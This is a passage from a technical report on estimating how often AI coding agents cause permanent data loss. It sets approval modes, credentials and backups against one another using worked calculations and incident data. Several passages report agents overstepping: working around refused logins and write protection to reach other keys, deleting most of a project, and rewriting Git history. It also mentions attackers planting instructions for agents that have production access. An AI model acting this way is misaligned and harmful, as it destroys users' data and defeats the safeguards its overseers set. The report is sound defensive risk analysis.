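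Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the conditions tend to occur together, negative if they tend to occur apart, and zero if they are independent. When the conditions are independent within each group, it is a weighted sum. For each group, the analyst multiplies the group's share of sessions by how far its two rates are from the company averages:

0.1 × (0.8 − 0.26) × (0.6 − 0.105) + 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.26) × (0.05 − 0.105) = 0.0297

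Adding this to the product of the averages, 0.0273, gives 0.057, the true share with no review and production reach.

A covariance of 0.0297 corresponds here to a correlation of 0.22, which many researchers would call weak, but it doubles the share of sessions in which both conditions hold. The effect is larger for rarer conditions. If two conditions each hold in 1% of sessions and their correlation is 0.1, they coincide about 11 times as often as they would if they were independent.

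### Why the conditions might occur together

The simplest reason risky conditions cluster is that the same people make several of the choices that create them. A team rushing to meet a deadline may switch off approval prompts, paste the live database key into a settings file and put off testing the backups. An inexperienced team might do the same without noticing the risk.

Some evidence suggests that how much autonomy developers give agents depends more on their own habits than on the kind of work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%.

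Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with other precautions. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. None of 110 comparisons showed a significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access. High stakes didn't seem to make people more careful either. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

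The developers reported their own habits, and some of the correlation could come from people who tend to choose high ratings. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain all of it, because autonomy in documentation and research work had no link with careless approval. The survey also can't show whose machines held a live key or whose backups worked, which is a bigger limitation for estimating harm. It is evidence that different forms of weak supervision occur together, but that is only part of the clustering in the two-group example.

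A single design decision can also remove several protections. An agent that runs under a developer's account can use the developer's keys and delete both a project's files and its Git history. Choosing Full Access in Codex removes both the approval step and the sandbox, so it can raise L and E together. PocketOS's backups were tied to the volume they were meant to protect, so one request deleted both.

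Sometimes a user removes a protection because the job involves deleting things. In one case from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Destructive attempts are presumably more common during jobs like this, which is also when the protection is off.

Hard tasks may bring both broader access and less supervision. In Anthropic's API sample, human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence.

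That gap alone would cause only a modest error. Suppose half of a company's tool calls are on simple tasks and half are on complex ones. Production is within reach in 2% of the simple calls and 30% of the complex ones, and no human is involved in 13% of the simple calls and 33% of the complex ones. Both conditions then hold in 5.1% of all calls. Multiplying the averages gives 3.7%, which is too low by a factor of 1.4. An error as large as the one in the two-group example would need much larger differences in supervision, or a third condition that clusters with the other two.

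Salomon and colleagues describe three developers who had approvals off and production credentials within reach, a real case of two conditions coinciding. The developers had turned off approvals because the prompts interrupted their work. Their agents deleted temporary tables, but nothing in the set-up would have distinguished those tables from critical ones.

A report that listed only "approvals disabled" for this team, or only the credentials, would not have shown the danger. Salomon and colleagues therefore argue that security teams should assess the combination, and they propose testing whether this ranks risks more accurately than looking at one setting at a time. They don't offer the case as an estimate of how common such combinations are. The three developers were on the same team and may have copied one another's settings, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

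### Why they might occur apart

People may turn off approval prompts because they have made mistakes harmless. A developer who runs an agent in a disposable container with sample data has little reason to approve every command. Sessions without review would then be less likely than others to have access to production systems, so multiplying the overall share of sessions without review by the overall share with production access would overstate the risk.

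Developers report considering both the environment and the type of action when they grant permissions to agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. One interviewee was wary of letting agents delete anything and relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes.

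These answers and the survey by Wu and colleagues can both be right. The same developer may be more relaxed in a container than on a live server, while developers who are relaxed in general have no more safeguards than anyone else. The first pattern makes the risky conditions less likely to occur together, and the second means that safeguards don't offset the differences in people's habits. Which pattern matters more in a company depends on how much its developers differ and how often each moves between safe and dangerous environments.

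People's accounts of what they would do are also weaker evidence than their behavior. In the same survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% admitted to becoming less careful about permission requests over time, and only 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Respondents' scrutiny also depended on time pressure. A developer with sound rules about live systems may drop them during an outage, when the agent most needs access to production.

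Experienced users may keep better backups, which would partly offset their habit of approving commands automatically. No published study appears to have matched people's permission settings with the state of their backups. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice, which suggests that expertise goes with longer stretches of unsupervised work. The study defined expertise as command of the task at hand, so an accountant could qualify as an expert without knowing how to restore a database.

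On hard tasks, agents may also make up for some of the missing supervision. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although it may not have stopped at the right moments.

The same study includes the broadest evidence against clustering. Anthropic had Claude score almost a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, grouped similar calls and plotted each group's average scores. Few groups scored high on both. For example, deploying fixes to live web applications scored 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy.

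The scarcity of groups high in both risk and autonomy is reassuring about the amount of dangerous activity, but it doesn't show that the two tend to occur apart. If a tenth of the groups were high in risk, a tenth were high in autonomy, and the two were independent, only one group in a hundred would be high in both. That part of the plot would look sparse even if several times that many groups were in it.

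Each point is an average, so the group for live web applications could combine companies that approve every deployment with companies that approve none. Anthropic warns that its averages can hide the most extreme deployments. It also left out tasks that only a few customers performed, and it suspects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests.

The published evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the correlation is positive or negative, and it could differ between two companies in the same industry. The product of the averages can be far too low but only slightly too high in absolute terms, so a company that hasn't checked its own correlation shouldn't rely on that product.

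### Counting the conditions together

The check requires one record for each session, or preferably for each risky command, showing what kind of review applied, whether the agent had a working production credential, and whether the data it could reach had a usable backup. Companies often report these conditions separately, counting permission modes by session, credentials by machine and backups by database. Because the three percentages have different denominators, nobody can use them to calculate how often the conditions occur together.

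Suppose the two-group company records 2,000 sessions. It finds no review in 520, production reach in 210 and no usable backup in 280. The analyst compares the overlap with what independence would predict:

| Conditions in the same session | Predicted if independent | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| No review and production reach | 55 | 114 |
| All three | 8 | 50 |

The conditions cluster if the count is higher than predicted and tend to occur apart if it is lower. The analyst can use 50 ÷ 2,000 as the joint probability without knowing which teams or habits caused the overlap.

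The 2,000 sessions contain less information than 2,000 independent sessions would, because sessions by the same developer are alike. To account for this, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of sessions from each person and r is the correlation between them. Wu and colleagues attributed 27.6% of the variation in ratings of autonomy to the developer. If r is 0.276 and 40 developers contribute 50 sessions each, the divisor is 14.5, and the sample contains about as much information as 140 independent sessions. This value of r may be wrong for credentials or backups, but it suggests that recording a few sessions from every developer is better than recording hundreds from a few.

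Public incident reports can't replace this count. General databases of AI incidents don't consistently record details such as credentials and tool access, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which introduces a registry of 487 events involving agents to fill the gap. Even a complete registry of permanent losses couldn't show how often the conditions coincide in ordinary use. A permanent loss normally happens only when a command gets past review, reaches real data and leaves no copy to restore, so almost every case in such a registry would have all three conditions, even if they rarely coincide.

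*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* has the same problem. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of its 290 reports, but to tell whether it made harm more likely, we would also need to know what share of all agent use had automatic approval, including unreported sessions.

### Splitting the estimate by deployment type

A company can also calculate the joint probability separately for each type of deployment (each stratum, in statistical terms), such as laptops, build servers, disposable containers and agents that work directly on live systems. Deployment type is a good place to start because it largely determines which credentials and backups are present. Separate estimates also keep many harmless container sessions from hiding a few dangerous ones in the average.

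Review may depend more on the person than on the machine. If the survey by Wu and colleagues is a good guide, splitting the data by kind of work, such as testing or documentation, would hide most differences in supervision within each stratum. Splitting each deployment type by team would probably reveal more of them. The analyst should then also look for overlap within each stratum, since "laptops" could contain another pair of groups like those in the first example.

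The results should list every stratum's joint probability and its share of destructive attempts, starting with the worst stratum. For the two-group company, the main finding would be that 24% of the loose teams' sessions have production reach, no review and no usable backup. The company-wide figure of 2.5% describes neither group, since it is about a tenth of the loose teams' rate and 25 times everyone else's.

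Very small strata produce false alarms. Suppose that for each of 20 teams, the true probability that all the conditions occur together in a session is 2.5%, and the company samples 40 independent sessions per team. There is about an 80% chance that at least one team will have three or more sessions with all the conditions, giving it an observed rate at least three times the true one. The company should combine small teams or collect more sessions before it singles one out, and it should report the uncertainty next to the worst figure. It should still fix any dangerous combination it finds, even if a single case can't establish how common that combination is.

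### Peak risk

Averaging over time can hide danger, just as averaging over teams can. In CCPS's guideline, peak risk is the risk an activity carries while it is happening. In its summary of the guideline, AIChE warns that a company may fail to control a rare, short and potentially severe operation if it multiplies the risk by the fraction of the year the operation takes up. The result can look acceptable because the operation is rare, even if it is very dangerous each time.

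In the earlier example, a company had ten destructive attempts a year, with E at 0.1, L at 0.5 and M at 0.2, so one attempt in a hundred caused a permanent loss. Suppose the same company moves its database on two weekends a year. For those four days, the agent runs in bypass mode with an administrator's login, and the company pauses its backups to speed up the move. E, L and M are then all 1, so every attempt causes a permanent loss.

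| | Four days of moves | Rest of the year | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 0.11 | 9.89 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt causes a permanent loss | 1 | 0.01 | 0.021 |
| Permanent losses | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Slightly more than half of the year's expected losses come from four days. Averaging E, L and M over the year and then multiplying the averages gives 0.12 losses a year, or about one every nine years instead of one every five. This estimate is too low because all three conditions are at their worst on the same four days, which are only 1.1% of the year and so barely change the averages.

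The analyst needs to look at the peak risk even when the annual figure is correct. On each day of a move, the risk is 100 times its normal level even if attempts are no more frequent than usual, and they probably are more frequent, as in the earlier migration example. If the company tolerates one permanent loss every four years, the correct total of 0.21 a year is within its limit, so an analyst who looked only at that total might recommend nothing.

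AIChE's public guidance advises companies to consider and manage peak risk but doesn't prescribe a limit. A company could limit the risk on any single day as well as the annual risk, or require certain precautions before a dangerous operation starts. In this example, before each move, the company could make a fresh backup that the agent can't reach and test it. If that brings M back to 0.2, the expected losses from the moves fall from 0.11 a year to 0.02. The company could also have someone approve each deletion during the move, which would be tiresome every day but is manageable for four days a year.

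## Combining the factors into an estimate of harm

The worked estimate below is for a hypothetical company whose agents run 40,000 sessions and make 20 destructive attempts a year. The outcome being estimated is a permanent loss. Every input is an assumption, so another company would need to use its own numbers with this method.

### Three kinds of session

Half of the company's sessions run in a sandbox and 45% on ordinary workstations. The remaining 5% run unattended with production access.

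| Assumed input | Sandboxed | Workstation | Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Attempts per year (A) | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Probability that nothing stops the attempt (L) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Probability that it reaches valued data (E) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the loss is permanent (M) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Result: loss events per year (A × L × E)** | 0.09 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
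| **Result: permanent losses per year (H)** | 0.018 | 0.064 | 0.4 |

The high values of L are plausible for a company that relies mostly on manual approval, because people caught few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. M is higher for unattended sessions because the backups can expire if nobody notices a deletion for days.

The company should expect 1.41 loss events a year, of which 0.48 are permanent. That is about one permanent loss every two years, or a 38% chance of at least one in any year if losses occur independently. Unattended sessions account for 83% of the permanent losses but only 5% of the sessions.

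Published attempt rates can provide only a rough check on the 20 attempts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 11 episodes of damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent rewriting Git history and deleting uncommitted work. At that rate, 40,000 sessions would contain about 21 episodes. This is close to 20 only by coincidence, because the study counted damage rather than attempts, included harms other than deletion, and could detect only episodes in which the user objected. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless tasks with opportunities to overstep, and the agents did so in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. Those rates are far too high for ordinary work, because every task was designed to include such an opportunity, and in some cases the agent only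 read sensitive files.

### Two errors in the shortcut

Averaging each factor over all sessions and then multiplying the averages gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of 2.5. The averages are 0.86 for L, 0.0525 for E and 0.21 for M, so the estimate is 20 × 0.86 × 0.0525 × 0.21 = 0.19 permanent losses a year.

One error comes from averaging over sessions instead of attempts. Unattended sessions are 5% of sessions but account for 10% of attempts, so they get half the weight they should. Weighting by attempts changes the averages to 0.87, 0.075 and 0.22 and raises the estimate to 0.29.

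The other error is multiplying averages when the conditions cluster, as in the earlier example of the loose teams. Unattended sessions have the highest values of L, E and M, and averaging each factor separately hides this overlap. Correcting only this error, by multiplying within each type before adding but still weighting by sessions, also happens to give 0.29. The analyst has to correct both errors to get 0.48.

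### Putting ranges on the inputs

A single figure of 0.48 conceals how little the company knows about some of the inputs. The analyst can give each one a low and a high value:

| Input | Sandboxed | Workstation | Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 to 20 | 4 to 16 | 0.5 to 8 |
| L | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.0 |
| E | 0.0025 to 0.04 | 0.0125 to 0.2 | 0.25 to 1 |
| M | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
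| **Permanent losses per year** | 0.001 to 0.32 | 0.004 to 1.15 | 0.025 to 6.4 |

The range for unattended attempts is wide because it is based on a count of only two in a year. L has no range in the unattended column because these sessions have no review.

The last row uses interval arithmetic, which multiplies all the low values together and then all the high ones. Adding the results for the three types gives a total of between 0.03 and 7.9 permanent losses a year. If the ranges are right, the true figure lies within that interval, but it reaches either end only if every input is at its lowest value or every input is at its highest.

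A simulation gives a more useful range. In each run, the computer draws a value for every input from that input's range, calculates the three products and adds them. The draws are uniform on a logarithmic scale, so half the central estimate is as likely as double it. Over many thousands of runs, about 90% of the totals fall between 0.16 and 2.1 permanent losses a year, or from about one every six years to about two a year.

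The median of the simulated totals is about 0.55, close to the original estimate, but the mean is about 0.76 because doubling an input adds more harm than halving it removes. A company budgeting for losses should use the mean. If it has set a limit of one permanent loss a year, the chance of exceeding that limit is about 24%, even though the central estimate is below it.

The simulation draws each input independently. If one person guessed all three values of M, the values may all be too low for the same reason. The analyst can represent this by using one draw to move all three up or down together, which widens the range of the total.

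### Which input matters most

To find out which uncertainty matters most, the analyst moves one input at a time from its low value to its high value and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input varied | Total at low value | Total at high value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, unattended | 0.18 | 1.68 |
| Reaching valued data, unattended | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Permanent loss, unattended | 0.28 | 0.88 |
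| Reaching valued data, workstation | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Attempts, workstation | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Reaching valued data, sandboxed | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Review failing, workstation | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The number of unattended attempts has the largest effect on the total, but it takes the longest to measure because the company sees only about two a year. The company could measure E and M for unattended sessions within weeks by auditing credentials and testing restores. Better figures for the sandboxed sessions would hardly change the total.

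This table ranks the inputs by how much their uncertainty affects the estimate, not by how much the company could gain by changing them. It omits review of unattended sessions because there is clearly none. But if the company added an automatic reviewer that missed 17% of dangerous commands, the miss rate in Anthropic's test on 52 real actions, permanent losses from those sessions would fall from 0.4 to 0.07 a year.

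### Comparing two changes

Suppose the company is considering two other changes to its unattended sessions. Read-only credentials would reduce E from 0.5 to 0.1 rather than to zero, because some jobs would still need write access. Backups stored with a different provider under a separate login would reduce M from 0.4 to 0.1.

| Change | Loss events per year | Permanent losses per year | Permanent losses removed |
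|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.40 | – |
| Read-only credentials | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Off-platform backups | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

Each change alone removes about the same amount of harm, but making both doesn't remove 0.62 losses a year, because read-only credentials prevent some of the losses that backups would have reversed. Once the company has read-only credentials, backups remove only another 0.06 losses a year. The company should therefore recalculate the benefit of the remaining options after each change.

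Read-only credentials remove 80% of the harm from these sessions and backups remove 75%, whether there are two attempts a year or twenty. The company can therefore choose between them without knowing the attempt rate, which is its largest uncertainty, but it still needs that rate to decide whether either change is worth the cost.

The ranking depends on how well each change works. If the read-only credentials reduced E only to 0.2, they would remove 0.24 losses a year and the backups would rank higher. This could easily happen, since most of the restricted database roles that Kaya and colleagues tested still let agents delete rows. The backups could also work less well than assumed, because M falls to 0.1 only if the agent can't find a login for the other provider. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a recovery procedure can pass its tests while relying on credentials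 that would also let an intruder destroy the backups.

The comparison between backups and read-only credentials also depends on which outcome is measured. With backups, the company still has one deletion a year and the outage that follows, while read-only credentials prevent four out of five deletions. But backups also protect against disk failures and human mistakes, which this estimate leaves out.

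A third option, which also reduces M, is to delay deletions, as Railway did when it added a 48-hour delay after the PocketOS incident. If the company noticed and reversed three-quarters of deletions within the 48 hours, M would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, the same as with the backups.

Restrictions can also make agents less useful. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without the kinds of security controls companies commonly use. The strictest level limited network access, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. The success rate fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the cost per task rose for every agent. Seven of the tasks were impossible under those rules, which accounts for part of the drop. Read-only database credentials are a much narrower restriction and should interfere less with the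 agent's work, but the company should include the lost work when it compares the options.

### How precise the estimate should be

Engineers who use layer of protection analysis normally work in powers of ten and round towards the higher risk. For unattended sessions, rounding this way raises A from 2 to 10 and both E and M to 1, which gives ten permanent losses a year. The total for all three types is 11, or 23 times the original estimate, because the margins added by rounding each factor multiply.

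Rounding to the nearest power of ten is less extreme. Bridges and colleagues put the dividing line between 0.1 and 1 at about 0.3, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. By that rule, E and M for unattended sessions still become 1, but A does as well, and the total is 1.1 permanent losses a year.

Chemical plants have good reasons to use coarse values. According to data that Bridges and colleagues cite, a spring-loaded relief valve fails to open about 0.5% of the time on average, but the 90% range runs from 0.013% to 2.3%. Because of ranges like this, Bridges and colleagues allow for a factor-of-ten error in any LOPA result.

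A precise failure rate for a device can also leave out mistakes by the people who operate it. Companies that shared data for a CCPS guideline found that relief valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But 1% to 4% of the time, staff had accidentally left a neighbouring valve closed, which makes the relief valve useless. Bridges and colleagues report that the guideline's committee therefore set the failure probability at 10% until a site could show by independent audit that it did better, or had installed a more reliable arrangement. Similarly, if an engineer can pause backups and forget to restart them, the backup service's advertised reliability leaves out that risk.

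Coarse, conservative values are therefore reasonable when the inputs are guesses and the company only wants to know which scenarios need attention. In this example, they are enough to show that unattended sessions are the main problem. If the rounded-up total is still well below the limit, there is little point in refining it.

Finer values are worth the effort when the company has measured the inputs or has to choose between changes that improve a factor less than tenfold, or when the estimate is close to the limit. Reducing E from 0.5 to 0.2 removes 60% of the harm from unattended sessions, but an analyst who rounds both values up to 1 would see no benefit. *When to Switch from LOPA to Focused QRA* (2024), an industry conference paper, makes a similar case for more detailed methods, such as fault trees and event trees, when LOPA's simplifications keep it from giving reasonable results.

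It makes sense to calculate with the finer values and round only the result. A fair summary of this estimate is "about one permanent loss every two years, and possibly as many as two a year", because "0.482 a year" implies more precision than the estimate has. The gap between 0.32 and 0.30 in the comparison of controls is also too small to justify choosing one control over the other.

### What to do with zero observed cases

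If an audit finds no cases, entering 0 for that factor would remove the whole scenario from the estimate, however small the audit was. Statisticians use the rule of three instead: if something has happened in none of n independent trials, its true probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This bound is the probability p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no cases, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

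Suppose the company checks 60 sandboxed sessions and finds none that could reach valued data. The upper limit on E is then 3/60 = 0.05, five times the assumed value. Bringing the limit down to 0.01 would take 300 checks with the same result. The extra checks probably aren't worth doing, because an E of 0.05 would raise the total only from 0.48 to 0.55.

The same rule matters much more for unattended sessions. If the company introduces read-only credentials and nobody finds a way to delete live data in ten realistic tests, E could still be as high as 0.26. The approximation gives 0.3, which is slightly too high for so few trials. At 0.26, those sessions could cause 0.21 permanent losses a year, rather than the 0.08 in the comparison. Supporting the assumed value of 0.1 would take about 30 tests with the same result.

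The limit of 3/n should be the top of the range, because it would be too pessimistic as a central estimate. A reasonable central estimate is 0.7/n, the probability at which finding no cases would be about as likely as finding at least one. For the 60 sandboxed sessions, this is 0.012, close to the assumed 0.01.

The rule also works for rates. If a company has had no permanent losses in two years, the true rate is below about 3/2 = 1.5 a year. That limit is three times the estimate here, so two years without a permanent loss are no reason to discard the estimate.

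The trials have to be independent, and agent sessions often aren't. Tang and colleagues found that when one session contained a breakdown between the developer and the agent, the next session in the same repository had a 52% chance of containing one too, compared with 34% otherwise. Sandboxes can be even more alike. If the company creates all 60 from one template, a mistake in the template affects every session, so checking all 60 is little better than checking one.

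### When attempts depend on the conditions

The estimate so far assumes that A stays fixed when the company changes E or M. That assumption is wrong if the conditions affect how often agents make destructive attempts.

An agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it, as the PocketOS agent did. Lim and Neo found that agents usually worked around a file's write protection, though an explicit written rule stopped two of the three models from doing so.

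In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, about a third of the runs under the strictest controls hit at least one refusal. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network refusals each. Yet among the tasks that remained possible, the share of runs that stopped early barely rose, from 2.4% to 2.7%. These figures show how persistent agents can be, but they aren't rates of destructive attempts, because most of the blocked actions were presumably harmless, such as downloading a package.

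An agent's persistence also affects L. Suppose a reviewer misses 11% of dangerous commands and an agent tries three different commands for the same purpose. If the reviewer's misses are independent, the chance that at least one command gets through is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. An analyst who counts the three commands as one attempt should therefore use 0.30 for L, not 0.11.

The agent software can also change A. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which pauses to ask whether it should continue. An analyst who used the lower rate as A and then applied an L for human approval might count the same protection twice.

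The remedy is to divide the sessions by the situation the agent is in, and give each situation its own attempt rate:

H = Σ n꜀ × a꜀ × L꜀ × E꜀ × M꜀

Here c is a situation, n꜀ is the number of sessions a year in that situation, and a꜀ is the number of attempts per session. L꜀, E꜀ and M꜀ are the usual probabilities, each conditional on the situation and on the earlier steps having happened. Σ means the sum over all situations.

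The company's 2,000 unattended sessions illustrate the difference. Suppose the agent meets a refused login or similar obstacle in 200 of them, and those sessions account for half of the attempts. E is higher in those sessions because an agent that has looked for another key has often found one. The values of E assumed below have an average of 0.5, the original value. L is 1 and M is 0.4 throughout.

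| Unattended sessions | Sessions | Attempts | E | Permanent losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: no obstacle | 1,800 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Before: obstacle | 200 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| With read-only credentials: no obstacle | 1,400 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| With read-only credentials: obstacle | 600 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

Read-only credentials reduce E in both situations, but they also triple the number of sessions in which the agent hits an obstacle, so the new total is 0.24 permanent losses a year. If the analyst had kept the original two attempts, one in each situation, E would have averaged 0.1 and the estimate would have been 0.08, as in the earlier comparison. The credentials actually remove 0.16 losses a year, half as much as that comparison suggested, which makes off-platform backups the clearly better option.

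The company might also reduce the losses in the table by telling its agents that the refusals are deliberate. If this cut attempts after an obstacle by three-quarters, permanent losses would fall to 0.06 a year. The company could measure the actual change in the attempt rate with a trial on its own tasks, switching the restriction on for some sessions and off for others.

Attackers create a stronger form of dependence. Someone who hides instructions for an agent in a web page or code package may target agents with production access. The average E across all the company's sessions is 0.0525, but it is close to 1 for an attacker who can pick the exposed sessions, so using the average would make the estimate about 19 times too low. M may also be higher, since an attacker has a reason to delete the backups first.

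Attacks therefore need a separate scenario with its own attempt rate, and the rarity of exposed sessions should not lower its estimated harm. Halving the number of exposed sessions would halve the harm from random accidents, but an attacker could target the sessions that remain. Against attackers, the company gains more from protections that cover every exposed session than from reducing the number of sessions. One such protection is a backup that no agent's login can delete.

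## Checking the estimates against incidents and keeping them current

The hypothetical company with 40,000 sessions a year can't check its estimate of one permanent loss every two years just by waiting for losses to occur. Even if the true rate is twice as high, the company has a 38% chance of seeing no loss in a given year. Other companies' incidents, destructive attempts that did no damage, and re-enactments of known cases can test parts of the estimate sooner.

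### Comparing incidents with ordinary sessions

If 60% of known incidents happened in bypass mode, the mode looks dangerous only if it accounts for less than 60% of ordinary use. Medical researchers make this kind of comparison in case-control studies. They take people who have a disease and a similar group who don't, and compare how many in each group had been exposed to a suspected cause. According to *Real-world evidence for primary care*, the method's main advantage is that researchers can study a rare disease without following a large group for years. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) applies the method to software.

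Suppose several similar companies pool 50 loss events and draw 200 sessions at random from the same logs:

| | Loss events | Ordinary sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode | 30 (60%) | 50 (25%) |
| Other modes | 20 (40%) | 150 (75%) |

The odds of bypass mode are 30 to 20 among the losses and 50 to 150 among the sessions. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.5 ÷ 0.333 = 4.5. With so few cases, the true ratio could be from about 2.3 to 8.6.

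The companies drew the 200 sessions from all sessions, including any that ended in a loss. Under that kind of sampling, the odds ratio also estimates the risk ratio, as Kerr, Greenland and colleagues explain in *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* (2023). A bypass session is therefore 4.5 times as likely as another session to end in a loss.

The ratio doesn't show how likely a loss is. To estimate that, the companies need their total number of sessions. If they ran 100,000, the rate is 1.2 losses per thousand bypass sessions and 0.27 per thousand other sessions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about self-driving cars, whose crash counts are not risk estimates until someone defines the exposure, such as miles driven.

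### What can distort the ratio

People who use bypass mode may run longer sessions. If their sessions have five times as many tool calls as the others, as in the earlier example, bypass mode accounts for 62.5% of calls. Comparing the losses with a random sample of calls then gives a per-call risk ratio of (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (62.5 ÷ 37.5) = 0.9. Bypass mode is therefore no riskier per call, and a bypass session is riskier only because the agent makes more calls in it.

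That result can test the value of L. If E and M are the same in every mode, and attempts are proportional to calls, the ratio per call should equal 1 divided by the miss rate of the review used in the other sessions. The ratio should be about 1.2 if those sessions used manual approval, which misses 86% of dangerous commands, and about 9 if they used auto mode, which misses 11%. A sample of 200 calls would put the true ratio between 0.5 and 1.7, which fits manual approval. If the other sessions were actually in auto mode, something in the estimate is wrong. The classifier might miss far more than 11% of these commands, or developers might use bypass mode mainly where there is little to destroy.

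Severe losses are more likely to become public, and losses from bypass sessions may be more severe because nobody was there to limit the damage. If people are three times as likely to report a loss from a bypass session as any other loss, and the true loss rate in bypass sessions is 1.5 times the rate in other sessions, it will look 4.5 times as high.

Many reports don't mention the permission mode. Suppose only 30 of the 50 do, and 18 of those 30 describe incidents in bypass mode, again 60%. If none of the other 20 incidents happened in bypass mode, the ratio is 1.7, and if all of them did, it is 9.5.

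The comparison group can also bias an estimate. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* discusses a study of coffee and pancreatic cancer that compared the cancer patients with other hospital patients of the same doctors. Some of those other patients may have cut down on coffee because they were ill, which would make coffee look more dangerous than it is. Comparing public incidents with sessions at a company that forbids bypass mode would likewise make bypass mode look more dangerous than it is.

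Kerr and colleagues show that if exposure becomes more common during a study, an analysis that ignores dates pushes the estimated ratio towards 1. In one of their simulations, a true ratio of 2.5 came out as 2.31. Drawing comparison sessions from the same week as each incident fixes this, provided the true ratio is constant. In Claude Code, "other modes" mostly meant manual approval before August 2026 and auto mode afterwards, so the true ratio probably changed and each period needs its own estimate.

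In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) recommend a test for hidden causes, such as a careless team. For a risk ratio R, the test value is R + √(R(R − 1)), which is 8.5 when R is 4.5. A hidden cause could explain the whole ratio if it were 8.5 times as common in bypass sessions and made losses 8.5 times as likely. A smaller effect on losses is enough if the cause occurs almost only in bypass sessions. In this example, session length explains the whole ratio with a fivefold effect on losses.

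### What incident collections record

*The Agent Incident Registry* covers events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Its compilers searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. Each has a source, a supporting quotation, and labels for who acted, how much autonomy the agent had, what triggered the event and what followed. The compilers count harm as realized only if a real party suffered a consequence. If a researcher only showed that an attack would work, the compilers record a demonstrated capability.

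| How the event came to light | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Harm was realized in 38% of the records, but that share mostly reflects how many demonstrations the compilers found. Mixing demonstrations with real incidents can also make a condition look important when it isn't. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, harm was realized in 8% of cases where a person had to approve consequential actions and in 54% of cases where the agent was fully autonomous. But 23 of the 25 approval cases were vulnerability reports or demonstrations, which hardly ever involve harm, and the other two both caused harm. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't show that approval works.

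Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* website describes each record as coded for what the agent could access and whether a safeguard worked, but the sources rarely give enough detail to code these fields. Tool access is unknown in all 487 records, and safeguard performance is unknown in 390. Too few sources cover reversibility for the compilers to analyse it. If 80% of the 50 losses in the example had no recorded permission mode, the odds ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 35.

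In a larger search published by the security vendor Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, 2026) started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system caused harm with no attacker involved. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and grouped the reports before people reviewed them. The three main categories add up to 218 rather than 188, possibly because some cases belong to more than one category. The number of deletions is also inconsistent, at 65 in the text and 69 in the chart.

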